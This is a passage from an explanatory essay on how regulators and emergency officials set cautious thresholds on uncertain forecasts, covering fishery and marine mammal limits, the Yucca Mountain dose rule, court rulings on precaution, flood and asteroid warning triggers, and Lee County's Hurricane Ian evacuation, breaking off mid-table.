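Congress wrote a similar formula into the Marine Mammal Protection Act in 1994. It limits how many animals people may kill each year, mostly by accident in fishing gear, from each stock of whales, dolphins, seals and other marine mammals. Taylor, Scott and colleagues (2003), in *Suggested Guidelines for Recovery Factors for Endangered Marine Mammals*, give it as

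$$\text{PBR} = N_{\min} \times \tfrac{1}{2}R_{\max} \times F_r$$

PBR stands for "potential biological removal", the number of deaths allowed. $N_{\min}$ is a minimum estimate of the population, $R_{\max}$ is its fastest possible yearly growth rate, and $F_r$ is a recovery factor between 0.1 and 1.

The Act does not say which percentile counts as a minimum. Wade (1998), in *Calculating Limits to the Allowable Human-Caused Mortality of Cetaceans and Pinnipeds*, chose one by simulation. Each simulated population lost as many animals as the formula allowed when applied to imperfect surveys. Wade required at least 95 percent of the populations to pass two tests. Those that started at their most productive size had to be at or above it after 20 years, and those that started at 30 percent of the number their habitat could support had to recover to the most productive size within 100 years. With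 the minimum set at roughly the 20th percentile of the population estimate, enough populations passed both tests, for whales and dolphins and for seals and sea lions.

For a survey estimate $\hat{N}$ whose standard deviation is a fraction $CV$ of the estimate, the 20th percentile is

$$N_{\min} = \frac{\hat{N}}{\exp\!\left(0.842\sqrt{\ln(1+CV^2)}\right)}$$

Suppose a survey estimates 10,000 dolphins. The minimum is about 8,460 if the standard deviation is 20 percent of the estimate, and about 5,530 if it is 80 percent. With a growth rate of 4 percent and a recovery factor of 0.5, the limit is 85 deaths a year in the first case and 55 in the second. A more precise survey could therefore raise the limit by about half even if the estimate stayed at 10,000.

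The percentile allows only for the imprecision that the survey reports, not for bias, such as a method that consistently counts too many animals. Wade ran further simulations with plausible biases and found that a recovery factor of 0.5 was enough to pass both tests. The default for endangered species is 0.1. With that factor and a minimum of 350 animals, close to recent figures for the North Atlantic right whale, the formula allows 0.7 deaths a year.

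Wade started with the outcomes that managers wanted and searched for the percentile that produced them, whereas the fishing council chose an acceptable chance of error and accepted whatever outcomes followed. Anyone who disagrees with Wade's 20th percentile can therefore rerun the simulations with other goals. But Wade's method requires a model of what happens after the limit takes effect, and errors in that model can make the percentile too high or too low.

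### Mean or median at Yucca Mountain

Some regulators build in caution by choosing which average a forecast has to satisfy. If high values and low values are equally spread out, the mean and the median are the same. If a few values are very high, the mean can be far above the median. Suppose ten model runs project these yearly radiation doses, in millirem, for people living near a nuclear waste store:

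1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 5, 8, 25, 1,150

The median is 3 and the mean is 120. With a limit of 100, the store passes if the rule uses the median but fails if it uses the mean, and that failure is entirely due to the last run.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced this choice for Yucca Mountain, a planned waste repository in Nevada. In 2001 it set a radiation dose limit of 15 millirem a year for 10,000 years. Americans receive about 300 millirem a year from natural sources. According to EPA, a federal appeals court rejected the 10,000-year cut-off in 2004 because the National Academy of Sciences had advised protecting people at the time of greatest risk, which could come much later.

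EPA responded in 2005 by proposing a second limit of 350 millirem for the period up to a million years. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2008), compliance would depend on the mean dose for the first 10,000 years and on the median after that. EPA argued for the median on the grounds that a few extreme projections could dominate the mean over such a long period. Critics objected that the median barely responds to those projections, however bad they are.

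The final rule, EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008), cut the later limit to 100 millirem and used the mean for both periods, as the National Academy had recommended in 1995. The mean also suits radiation because regulators assume that harm rises in proportion to dose, so expected harm depends on the mean dose rather than the median. The choice mattered little for the repository's application, because the Energy Department projected a peak mean dose of about 2 millirem and a peak median of about 1, both far below the limit.

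For the lognormal distribution that the fishing council uses, the mean is the median multiplied by $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, which is 1.13 when $\sigma$ is 0.5 and 7.4 when $\sigma$ is 2. A limit on the mean therefore tightens as the spread grows, and at a $\sigma$ of 2 it requires about 84 percent of the distribution to be below the limit. With an even wider spread, the result depends on events so rare that nobody can estimate their probability well. EPA left out the rarest events, and Clark (2009) lists the cut-off as a chance of 1 in 100 million a year, which still comes to about 1 percent over a million years.

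The mean is the cautious choice only if the long tail is on the harmful side. For a fish stock, the long tail consists of high overfishing levels, which would mean the stock could support a larger catch. If $\sigma$ were 0.5, setting the council's limit at the mean instead of the median would raise the catch by 13 percent and the chance of overfishing from 50 to 60 percent. Forecasts of when AI will reach a given capability usually have a long tail of late dates, so a rule based on the mean date would trigger later than one based on the median.

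### What American courts allow

American agencies can be only as cautious as the statute behind the rule permits. The Marine Mammal Protection Act requires a minimum population estimate that gives reasonable assurance that the population is at least that large, which means using a low percentile. Fisheries law requires managers to prevent overfishing. Under that law, in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Daley* (2000), the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, rejected a summer flounder quota that had at most an 18 percent chance of meeting its conservation target, holding that the chance had to be at least 50 percent.

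The D.C. Circuit also limited how much caution an agency may apply under a different law, the Endangered Species Act, in *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2023). The Act requires the fisheries service to use the best available data to decide whether a fishery is likely to jeopardise a protected species. Right whales die after becoming tangled in fishing ropes, but investigators can seldom tell which fishery a rope came from. The service filled such gaps with pessimistic assumptions, arguing that Congress wanted endangered species to have "the benefit of the doubt", a phrase from a 1979 congressional report.

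The court disagreed. It held, as quoted by the Climate Litigation Database, that the Act did not let the service favour a species by "relying upon worst-case scenarios or pessimistic assumptions". The judges reasoned that the Act requires the service to judge what is likely, and that a phrase in a report cannot change the Act's text. The D.C. Circuit (2023) threw out the service's opinion as it applied to lobster and Jonah crab, and sent the rule restricting gear back to the service. The ruling had little effect on boats at first, because Congress had already declared in December 2022 that the existing rule would satisfy the law until the end of 2028.

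In *Turning Tides*, Allan criticises the ruling for weakening the protection of endangered species and argues that it stops the service from using predictive models to assess jeopardy. But the court's wording still allows the service to model the whale population, as long as it uses its best estimates of the inputs instead of its most pessimistic ones. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig, in *The Endangered Species Act and the Precautionary Principle*, also expected the ruling to matter beyond the lobster fishery, though they did not see this as a loss.

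The Supreme Court has since told judges, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, so an agency that reads a preference for caution into a vague law can't expect judges to accept that reading. But in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about environmental reviews, the court told judges to defer heavily to agencies' scientific and predictive judgements. The two rulings suggest that an agency can more easily defend its estimate of $\sigma$ than its right to tilt the result toward caution. If lawmakers want an AI regulator to act on the early end of a timeline forecast, the safest course is to write that into the statute.

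### The European approach

Caution has a firmer legal basis in the European Union, because the EU's treaty requires environmental policy to rest on the precautionary principle. The courts also apply the principle to public health. The leading case is *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council*, which the EU's Court of First Instance decided in 2002.

Pfizer made virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed to speed up growth. The EU banned this use in 1998 because resistant bacteria might pass from animals to people and make a related human medicine less effective. The EU's own scientific committee thought the evidence did not justify a ban. An EU court still upheld it, holding that the authorities need not wait until a risk is fully apparent.

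The judgment also bars authorities from acting on a purely hypothetical risk or demanding that a product carry no risk at all. They must first obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow, and if they reject their experts' conclusion, they need scientific reasons of comparable quality. They must also weigh the costs of acting.

Courts have since enforced the last of these duties. On 17 May 2018, the EU's General Court decided two cases about insecticides that can harm bees. In *Bayer CropScience v. Commission*, it upheld most of the restrictions on three neonicotinoids, and the Court of Justice rejected Bayer's appeal in 2021. But in *BASF Agro v. Commission*, the General Court struck down restrictions on fipronil because the European Commission had not assessed their likely effects.

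Both legal systems therefore require scientific evidence and reject speculation. They differ in what an agency may do when good evidence leaves the answer uncertain. European authorities may openly choose the cautious action. Under the American Endangered Species Act, the service must decide what is likely and can't compensate for uncertainty by choosing pessimistic inputs.

A regulator can make a forecast trigger more cautious by lowering the threshold or by raising the forecast. A river town that acts at a 30 percent chance of flooding could lower its threshold to 10 percent because floods are costly, or it could keep the threshold and tell its forecasters to assume the heaviest plausible rain. Either change would make the town act sooner, but the second would make the published forecast overstate the chance of a flood, misleading people who use it for other decisions.

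### The harm done by caution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long argued that precaution is incoherent if it counts only the harm from failing to act, because acting can do harm too. Pacific fishing communities make a practical version of this complaint. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *November 15-19, 2025* (2025) attributes steep cuts in catch limits partly to new science and partly to "staleness penalties", the council's name for the margin that grows with an assessment's age. Boats often catch several species together, so a low limit on one can keep them from fishing for others that are plentiful.

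The growing margin explains little of the largest cuts in catch limits. Between 2020 and 2025, the limit for canary rockfish fell by 58 percent. Over the same period, the margin for a stock with good data and a two-year-old assessment rose from 4.4 percent to 6.5 percent, which would lower the limit by only about 2 percent. Most of the fall must have come from other causes, chiefly lower estimates of what the stock could sustain. The margin matters more for stocks with poor data, where the reduction at the 45 percent setting has risen from about 17 percent to 22 percent.

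A stated margin also implies a price for the harm on each side. Suppose that one more tonne of fish is worth $a$ if the stock can sustain it and does damage $b$ if it can't. If the chance of overfishing at the limit is $P$, raising the limit by a tonne gains $(1-P)a$ on average and loses $Pb$. The limit is right when these are equal:

$$\frac{b}{a} = \frac{1-P}{P}$$

Accepting a 45 percent chance of overfishing therefore means treating each tonne overfished as 1.2 times as bad as a tonne left uncaught. At 40 percent the ratio is 1.5, and at 20 percent it would be 4. So the rule takes account of the catch lost to caution, and a fishing community that thinks 1.5 is too high can argue for a lower ratio. If a rare species keeps boats away from several common ones, $a$ is higher for that species, and so is the best $P$. The *Daley* ruling prevents the council from going above 50 percent, even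 if the calculation gives a higher figure.

Caution is much harder to dispute when it is built into a forecast's assumptions than when it is written into the rule. Suppose a risk estimate multiplies five uncertain factors, each lognormal with a $\sigma$ of 0.5, and an analyst uses the 80th percentile of each. The result is about the 97th percentile of the risk, which implies a ratio of harms of more than 30 to 1. Nobody chose that ratio, and a reader would be unlikely to notice it because each of the five inputs looks reasonable.

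Defenders of explicit margins add that the margins shrink as evidence improves. After scientists assessed vermilion, sunset and squarespot rockfish off California in 2021, those species moved from the "poor" data group to the "moderate" one, and the margin for their stock group became smaller. But fishing crews can't order an assessment, and their limit falls each year until the government pays for a new one, so the growing margin partly penalizes them for someone else's delay.

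People can also challenge the margin only if they can see how officials calculate it. The 45 percent cap is in the council's published fishery plan, but the yearly growth in $\sigma$ is only in the technical instructions for assessments. In 2025 the scientists applied a new formula that made $\sigma$ grow faster for species with high natural death rates. In the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Groundfish Advisory Subpanel Report on Adopt Stock Assessments* (2025), the council's industry advisers objected to this "behind-the-scenes change" and asked for public review of any change to $\sigma$. The Pacific Fishery Management Council (2026) put $\sigma$ on its November 2026 agenda as part of a wider discussion of how it manages risk.

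Officials can also set the margin aside when it would cut catch limits steeply. In January 2026 the National Marine Fisheries Service issued an emergency rule, *Fisheries Off West Coast States; Pacific Coast Groundfish Fishery; Emergency Action* (2026), that raised that year's limits for canary rockfish, petrale sole and shortspine thornyhead. Widow rockfish also faced a steep cut. Its limit in 2025 was 11,237 tonnes, and the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *April 8-12, 2026* (2026) shows that the usual rule would have reduced it to 4,596 tonnes in 2027, below an overfishing level of 4,916 tonnes.

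The council's scientists instead recommended calculating the overfishing level differently, which gave 6,239 tonnes. The council then adopted a limit of 6,238 tonnes for both 2027 and 2028 (Pacific Fishery Management Council, *June 12-15, 2026*, 2026). The scientists considered this justifiable, but only in this case. By the usual formula, a margin of one tonne means accepting a 49.99 percent chance of overfishing. With the usual margin, the new overfishing level would have raised the limit by about 1,240 tonnes. Cutting the margin to one tonne added about 400 more, so changing the central estimate raised the limit about three times as much as reducing the margin did.

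## Timing the trigger and testing it on past forecasts

Fishing councils set their limits for a year or more at a time, but flood officials also have to choose how many days ahead to act, and the spread is wider the further ahead they look. Suppose the river town's central forecast stays at 3 metres all week, and the spread narrows from 2 metres a week ahead to 1 metre four days ahead and half a metre on the last day. The chance of passing 4 metres falls from 31 percent to 16 and then to 2. A 30 percent trigger fires a week ahead, and three days later the town learns that it probably acted unnecessarily. If the central forecast is 5 metres instead, the chance rises from 69 percent to 84 and then to 98. A town that waited for 90 percent certainty would have about a day left to act.

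Some standard warning measures react late for this reason. ECMWF's extreme forecast index measures how far an ensemble departs from the usual weather for that place and time of year. *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (Ben Bouallègue, 2023) examines the index before the rain that flooded parts of Belgium and western Germany on 14 July 2021. The index showed at most a weak signal six days ahead and a strong one a day ahead. It can reach high values only when the runs lie close together, so a trigger with a fixed threshold on the index tends to fire when little time is left.

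Ben Bouallègue tested an alternative that finds the most extreme event whose forecast chance is higher than its usual chance. It gave a strong signal six days ahead and was better than the older index at identifying which days would bring extreme rain, especially at long lead times. But the early signal covered a large part of Europe, so a mayor in western Germany would have known to pay attention but not which valley to evacuate.

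### Acting in stages

Officials can act in stages instead of choosing a single moment. They take cheap, reversible steps on an early, uncertain forecast and delay the expensive ones until a later forecast confirms it.

Suppose the town's early action costs 2 million and would prevent a loss of 20 million, which gives a cost-loss threshold of 10 percent. The seven-day forecast gives an 8 percent chance of a flood. Two days later, a new forecast has a one-in-five chance of raising that to 40 percent, and otherwise will lower it to zero. The town could spend 0.1 million of the 2 million now on checking lists of households and moving supplies. If it waits for the new forecast without preparing, it will have time to prevent only half the loss.

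| Plan | Average gain, in millions |
|---|---|
| Do everything now | 8% × 20 − 2 = −0.4 |
| Do nothing until the new forecast | 20% × (40% × 10 − 2) = 0.4 |
| Prepare now, and finish if the chance rises to 40% | 20% × (40% × 20 − 1.9) − 0.1 = 1.1 |

Preparing beats waiting here at any seven-day probability above about 1 percent, a tenth of the threshold for doing everything at once.

Forecast-based aid works in the same way. A readiness trigger starts preparations, and an activation trigger releases the main help. If the danger fades in between, a stop rule, which Red Cross plans call a stop mechanism, ends the work. Under Nepal's UN-funded rule, most of the money stays locked until the activation trigger is met, so nobody has to decide to stop. A stop rule doesn't help with steps that can't be undone, such as sending cash, which is a reason to put those steps last.

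Agencies also have to agree on funding beforehand. If they had to raise it after the readiness trigger fired, fundraising would use up the days gained by the forecast.

Some early steps are easy to take but do harm if they are reversed. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2022), in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, give the example of public warnings, because withdrawing one damages the forecaster's reputation. They used rainfall forecasts from New South Wales and assumed that withdrawing an early warning was 15 times as bad as warning only at the standard time, one day ahead. With a threshold of 25 percent one day ahead, the best threshold two days ahead was 35 percent for an automated system and 40 percent for the forecasters' official product. A warning service may therefore need a higher threshold early on, unlike an aid agency checking its lists, which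 needs a lower one.

### The Bangladesh floods of 2020

The UN's 2020 pilot in Bangladesh is one of the few activations that have been carefully evaluated (Pople, Hill and colleagues, *The Importance of Being Early*, 2026). The readiness trigger fired on 4 July, and the World Food Programme (WFP) began phoning households on existing aid lists to check their details, without telling them a flood was coming. On 11 July the activation trigger fired, which was set for water at least 0.85 metres above the official danger level.

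WFP tried to reach 40,000 households and paid 23,434 of them 4,500 taka each, enough for about two weeks' food. More than half got the money on 14 July, three days before the forecast peak at the central gauge. The flood reached most villages later than it reached the gauge, so households had the money an average of seven days before their local peak. The last payments went out on 30 July, after the water had peaked in many places.

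WFP had no time to run a randomised trial. In its haste, it could sign up only one mobile-money company, bKash, so it left out households on the same lists that had no working bKash account, and these served as the comparison group. Pople and colleagues surveyed 6,803 paid households and 2,235 unpaid ones by phone, ten to twelve weeks after the payments. The "paid" column adds the estimated effect to the figure for unpaid households.

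| Outcome | Unpaid | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Took any action before the flood | 53% | 59% |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | 21% |
| Children ate three meals the day before the survey | 80% | 84% |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| An adult went a whole day without food during the flood | 29% | 11% |

The last row comes from a smaller survey, done five months after the payments, that relied on people's memory of the flood. By then the differences in children's meals and life satisfaction had disappeared, although adults in households that got the money were eating better.

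The comparison is reasonable because a bKash account can lapse for reasons that have little to do with how well a household copes with a flood, such as its owner changing a SIM card. It is still imperfect, because respondents in paid households had slightly more schooling and nobody had surveyed either group before the flood. When Pople and colleagues looked only at respondents without schooling, the effects on meals and life satisfaction remained, but those on preparation and lost property were no longer statistically significant.

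The evaluation also compares households that got cash with households that got none, rather than early cash with late cash. Households that got the money a day earlier relative to their local peak did slightly better on two measures, but neither result was statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. The case for the trigger therefore depends on how slow the alternative was. In 2019, cash from the same UN fund arrived about 100 days after the flood peaked. A fund that could pay within a week of a flood would gain less from using a forecast, and it would make fewer mistakes about whom to pay.

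Because the flood came, the evaluation can't show what a false alarm would have cost. Pople and colleagues point out that the money would still have gone to poor households, who spent most of it on food. That benefit lowers the threshold for paying. If 1.5 million of the river town's 2 million was paid to households in cash, and the town counted half of that as a benefit even without a flood, the net cost would be 1.25 million and the threshold about 6 percent instead of 10.

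### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Asteroid watchers use staged thresholds too. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories and space agencies, sends the UN a formal notice when an asteroid wider than 10 metres has more than a 1 percent chance of hitting Earth. UN-SPIDER's *Near Earth Objects* recommends that planning on the ground for an impact start when the chance reaches 10 percent.

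A telescope in Chile detected the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It was 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a local area, and might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. The estimated probability of impact passed 1 percent in late January, and the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) issued its first notice of a possible impact on 29 January. A few days later, the network set three conditions for issuing another notice (IAWN, 2025, meeting summary): the probability rising above 10 percent, falling below 1 percent, or still being above 1 percent when the asteroid faded from view around April.

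A separate UN-backed group, which plans space missions to deflect asteroids, also had a 1 percent threshold, but only for asteroids wider than 50 metres. With both the size and the probability near these limits, the group decided on 3 February to keep monitoring before doing anything more (European Space Agency, 2025).

NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reports that the estimated probability of impact rose to 2.3 percent and then, on 18 February, to 3.1 percent, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. ESA's estimate peaked at 2.8 percent. NASA's estimate fell to 1.5 percent on 19 February, 0.28 percent on 20 February and 0.004 percent by 24 February.

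This looks like a false alarm followed by a correction, but the calculations were sound throughout. Errors in an orbit build up mostly along the asteroid's path, so its possible positions on the day form a long, thin strip. If the strip crosses Earth, the chance of an impact is roughly the share of the strip that Earth covers, weighted by how likely that part of it is. Let $\mu$ be the distance from the best estimate to Earth's centre, measured along the strip, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the error, and $R$ Earth's radius. Then, for a long strip,

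$$p \approx \frac{2R}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-\mu^2/2\sigma^2}$$

As observations shrink $\sigma$, Earth covers a larger share of the strip but lies further out in the tail of the distribution. The impact probability rises until $\sigma$ equals $\mu$ and then falls sharply, just as the collision probability in a diluted satellite warning does when tracking improves.

The table compares an asteroid whose best-estimate path stays 100,000 kilometres from Earth's centre with one heading straight for Earth. It uses 6,400 kilometres for Earth's radius and leaves out Earth's gravity.

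| Spread | Best estimate misses by 100,000 km | Best estimate is a direct hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 km | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 300,000 km | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| 100,000 km | 3.1% | 5.1% |
| 50,000 km | 1.4% | 10% |
| 30,000 km | 0.07% | 17% |

Both asteroids cross the 1 percent threshold at almost the same moment, and no one could tell them apart at that stage. Officials therefore cannot assume that a rise from 1 to 3 percent will continue. If the probabilities are calibrated, an asteroid at 3 percent will end at zero in 97 cases out of 100 and climb to certainty in the other 3.

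Calibration also limits how often the later stage can follow the earlier one. If 1,000 asteroids each have exactly a 1 percent chance of impact, ten will hit. One in ten of those that reach 10 percent will hit, so no more than 100 can reach it. At least nine in ten of IAWN's first notices should therefore end without a second-stage alert, even if the astronomers make no mistakes. In any staged trigger on the same event, the share of first-stage alerts that reach the second stage can't exceed the readiness threshold divided by the activation threshold.

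Popular Science's *How do scientists calculate the probability that an asteroid could hit Earth?* suggests waiting for more data, or publishing other measures, to avoid confusing and frightening people. But waiting quietly can mean missing the chance to collect that data. By the time of the notice about asteroid 2024 YR4, it was so faint that only larger telescopes could still measure it usefully. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) reports that observations with some of the world's largest telescopes in the second half of February brought the probability down, and that IAWN was crucial in coordinating them. Without those observations, the figure might have stayed near 3 percent until the asteroid came back into view in 2028. In this case, the early stage produced the evidence that cancelled the later one.

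The estimated chance of a lunar impact then followed the same pattern. It was 0.8 percent in mid-February 2025 and later reached about 4.3 percent, the figure given in *Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Measurements by the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 ruled out an impact. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) estimates that the asteroid will pass 22,900 kilometres from the Moon, with a standard deviation of 800 kilometres.

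Astronomers can calculate in advance how much a night's observations will narrow the spread in their forecast, so they know when waiting will help. Forecasters of AI progress can't. Their spread may stay wide until the capability arrives, so a second stage that waits for it to narrow might not fire in time.

### A yearly trigger on the Colorado River

The rules for sharing a shortage on the Colorado River do not use the forecast's spread. Under guidelines from 2007, the US Bureau of Reclamation decides each August how much water Arizona and Nevada must give up the following year. It projects the level of the Lake Mead reservoir on 1 January, using the inflow it considers most probable. If the projected level is 1,075 feet or lower, the two states together lose 333,000 acre-feet (an acre-foot is about 1,200 cubic metres). They lose 417,000 acre-feet if it is below 1,050 feet and 500,000 if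 it is below 1,025.

In August 2025 the projection was about 1,056 feet, so 2026 fell in the first tier. The chance of a level below 1,050 feet was about 2 percent if the projection's typical error was 3 feet and 27 percent if it was 10 feet, but the tier would be the same in both cases. Using the central projection in effect triggers each tier when the chance of falling below its level reaches roughly 50 percent, regardless of how much harm an unexpected shortage would do compared with an unnecessary cut. The bureau also publishes projections for drier and wetter conditions, but they don't set the tier.

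For the coming January this loses little, because most of the water entering Lake Mead comes from scheduled releases upstream at Lake Powell. It loses more over two or three years, when the snowfall is unknown and farms and cities still have time to adjust cheaply. A 2019 agreement partly addresses this with a provision that works like a readiness trigger. If a projection shows Lake Mead at or below 1,030 feet within two years, the provision requires only that the federal government and the states meet to discuss further water savings.

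The 2007 guidelines cover operations only through 2026. In negotiations over what should follow, the seven Colorado River states discussed tying releases from Lake Powell to the river's average natural flow over the previous three years. Using a measurement instead of a projection would leave less to argue about, but cuts would come only after dry years had begun to pull the average down.

### Keeping a trigger from flickering

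A forecast that stays close to the threshold can switch a trigger on and off repeatedly. Suppose the town's daily forecasts of a flood are 28, 31, 29, 32, 27 and 33 percent. With a single 30 percent threshold, the town opens its shelters on the second, fourth and sixth days and closes them on the third and fifth. The weather has hardly changed over this period, but a few runs crossing the 4-metre line can produce swings of this size.

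One remedy is to use separate thresholds for starting and stopping. If the town opens the shelters at 30 percent and closes them only below 20, it opens them once and keeps them open. The gap should reflect the cost of switching. Suppose a day with the shelters open costs 25 percent of the loss they would prevent if a flood came that day, and opening or closing them costs another 5 percent. Considering each day separately, opening is worthwhile when the chance of a flood exceeds 25 + 5 = 30 percent, and closing is worthwhile when it drops below 25 − 5 = 20 percent. Between 20 and 30 percent, the town does best to leave the shelters as they are.

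A persistence rule instead requires the signal to last. EFAS used to require three consecutive model runs above its threshold. If random error alone pushes one run in ten over the threshold, and the errors are independent, it will push three runs in a row over only once in 1,000. Successive runs use the same model and much of the same data, so false alarms are more likely than that. Waiting also reduces lead time. With one run a day, waiting for the third cuts a five-day warning to three days. In the town's sequence, a rule requiring even two days in a row above 30 percent would never fire.

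The readiness trigger in Bangladesh required a single forecast to show more than a 50 percent chance of three consecutive days of very high water. Requiring the high water to last, instead of requiring consecutive forecasts to agree, screened out brief peaks without making anyone wait for another forecast.

For 2024 YR4, IAWN used a 1 percent threshold for both the alert and the all-clear, but it waited before sending the all-clear. According to the UN space office's announcement, which Gondola (2025) reposted, the probability fell below 1 percent on 21 February and the network kept monitoring to confirm the drop. It sent the final notice three days later. A short delay does little harm when the possible impact is seven years away, but it would be harder to defend if it kept a motorway closed or a hospital evacuated.

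### Testing a trigger on past forecasts

Before they adopt a rule, officials can run it on old forecasts and count how often it would have been right. Two figures usually summarise the result. With $h$ hits, $m$ misses and $f$ false alarms,

$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{h}{h+m}, \qquad \text{false-alarm ratio} = \frac{f}{h+f}$$

The hit rate is the share of events for which the trigger fired, and the false-alarm ratio is the share of firings not followed by an event. In Hassan's test, the Bangladesh readiness trigger had two hits, three misses and three false alarms, so its hit rate was 40 percent and its false-alarm ratio was 60 percent.

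Neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm ratio is enough alone, since a trigger that always fires has a perfect hit rate and one that almost never fires can have no false alarms. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology sets targets for both: in each region each year, its fire weather warnings should have a hit rate of at least 70 percent and a false-alarm ratio of at most 40 percent. Taggart and colleagues at the bureau examined these targets using an idealised system with perfectly calibrated forecasts. They found that warning at a probability of about 30 percent was a workable way to meet both, but the best threshold depended on how sharp the forecasts were and how often the event occurred.

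Regions with fewer events need better forecasts to meet the same targets. Suppose a system catches 80 percent of dangerous days and wrongly warns on 1 percent of the others. If 50 days in 1,000 are dangerous, it gives 40 correct warnings and about 10 false alarms, so 19 percent of its warnings are false. If only 5 days in 1,000 are dangerous, it gives 4 correct warnings and still about 10 false alarms, so 71 percent are false.

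Luck matters as well when events are few. Consider a good system, with a long-run hit rate of 80 percent and a long-run false-alarm ratio of 30 percent. If each event and each warning is independent, the binomial formula gives the chance that it fails a target in a particular year:

| Events, or warnings, in the year | Fails the hit-rate target | Fails the false-alarm target |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49% | 22% |
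| 5 | 26% | 16% |
| 10 | 12% | 15% |
| 50 | 3% | 5% |

With only three events, the system has to catch all of them, because two out of three is only 67 percent. The Bangladesh result is just as uncertain. A trigger with a true hit rate of 70 percent would catch two or fewer floods out of five about 16 percent of the time, so Hassan's test doesn't rule out a fairly good trigger.

Annual targets can also distort the warnings. Taggart and colleagues describe a forecaster who, late in the year, has a comfortable hit rate but too many false alarms. The forecaster can then best meet both targets by warning only when the event is nearly certain, which leaves the public less protected for the rest of the season.

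One proposal is to fix a penalty for each kind of error in advance and add the penalties up. If the penalty is $\alpha$ for a miss and $1-\alpha$ for a false alarm, a forecaster minimises the expected total by warning whenever the probability of the event exceeds $1-\alpha$. This is another form of the cost-loss rule, and the best threshold stays the same throughout the year. With $\alpha$ at 0.75, a miss counts three times as much as a false alarm and the threshold is 25 percent.

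They tested this on two years of next-day rain forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales. At the 25 percent threshold, the automated system caught 44 percent of the cases with more than 50 millimetres of rain, and 47 percent of its warnings were false alarms. The official forecasts, which meteorologists edit by hand, caught 66 percent, and 61 percent of their warnings were false alarms. Neither system was better on both measures, and their penalty scores, which also gave extra weight to rain above 100 millimetres, were so close that the difference could have been chance.

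Neither system's probabilities were well calibrated in the test, either. The official forecasts scored best with a threshold of 34 percent and the automated ones with 16 percent, although the costs were the same for both. Switching a rule from one source to the other without changing its threshold would therefore produce too many or too few warnings.

Old forecasts may also differ from the ones the trigger will use. Forecasting centres keep changing their models, so they rerun the current version on past dates to produce "reforecasts". The ECMWF set that Ben Bouallègue used has ten runs per forecast, twice a week, over 20 years, whereas the live forecast has 50 runs. With only ten runs, the share that predict a flood depends partly on chance, so a test on reforecasts can make the trigger look more prone to false alarms than it will be in use. Twenty years also include only about four 1-in-5-year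 floods at any one gauge. Planners can include more floods in the test by adding gauges, but neighbouring gauges often flood in the same storm, and every forecast in the test comes from the same model.

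## How officials and the public read and act on the probability

Even a well-tested trigger has no effect until someone acts on it. In September 2022, Lee County, on Florida's Gulf coast, had written thresholds for ordering evacuations before a hurricane. The forecasts for Hurricane Ian passed those thresholds on a Sunday night, but the county issued its first evacuation order 32 hours later, on Tuesday morning. Ian's storm surge, the seawater a storm pushes ashore, killed 41 people, 36 of them in Lee County, according to WUSF (2023).

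### Lee County's thresholds

When Ian arrived, Lee County was using an emergency plan (Lee County, 2018) that included a chart with probabilities down the side and water heights along the top. Each cell named a zone to evacuate, from A, which includes the barrier islands, to E. The table gives the lowest surge at which the plan called for evacuating a zone.

| Chance of the surge | Zone A | Zone B | Zone C |
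|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 feet | 9 feet | 16 feet |
| 20% | 5 feet | 9 feet | 16 feet |
| 40% | 4 feet | 8 feet | 12 feet |
| 60% | 3 feet | 8 feet | 12 feet |

The plan gives no costs or losses for these cells, but the cost-loss rule gives a rough ratio between them. Evacuating Zone A at a 10 percent chance of 6 feet of water implies that the evacuation costs about a tenth of the harm it would prevent. The threshold for 4 feet is 40 percent, which implies a cost of about two fifths of the harm. If an evacuation costs the same in both cases, the planners treated 6 feet of water as about four times as harmful as 4 feet.

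These thresholds replaced a more cautious practice. Until 2010 the county planned "just in case", for a hurricane one category stronger than the forecast. Then the National Hurricane Center issued new maps showing near-worst-case surge, and planning from them would have meant moving far more people. After consulting 33 agencies, organisations and municipalities, the county switched to evacuating "just in time". According to its plan, "over-evacuation" can do as much harm as evacuating too few people.

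Hurricane Irma strengthened that worry in 2017. Daniel Noah, a National Weather Service meteorologist, estimated that a fifth of the six million people who evacuated for Irma didn't need to, according to WGCU's *Did Lee County’s “Just-in-Time” evacuation protocol for Hurricane Ian cost lives?* On the Sunday before Ian, Florida's emergency chief, Kevin Guthrie, reminded residents of Irma's unnecessary evacuations and told them to stay put for now.

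### The last 64 hours

*The Hurricane Investigation*, by the local television station Fox 4, gives the surge probabilities and the county's internal e-mails. The table combines these with the surge heights and times from Lee County's *Hurricane Ian After-Action Report* (2023) and from *Florida's Lee County ordered first evacuations more than a day after forecasts* (Miller, Hilk and Devine, 2022).

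| Time | Forecast or weather | What the county did |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday, 11 p.m. | 50–69% chance of at least 4 feet, 40–49% of at least 6 feet | Watched the storm from a partly staffed emergency centre |
| Monday, 11 a.m. | Similar probabilities | Had declared a local emergency that morning |
| Monday, 3 p.m. | | Told residents it had made no decision, but that it was "OK to go now" |
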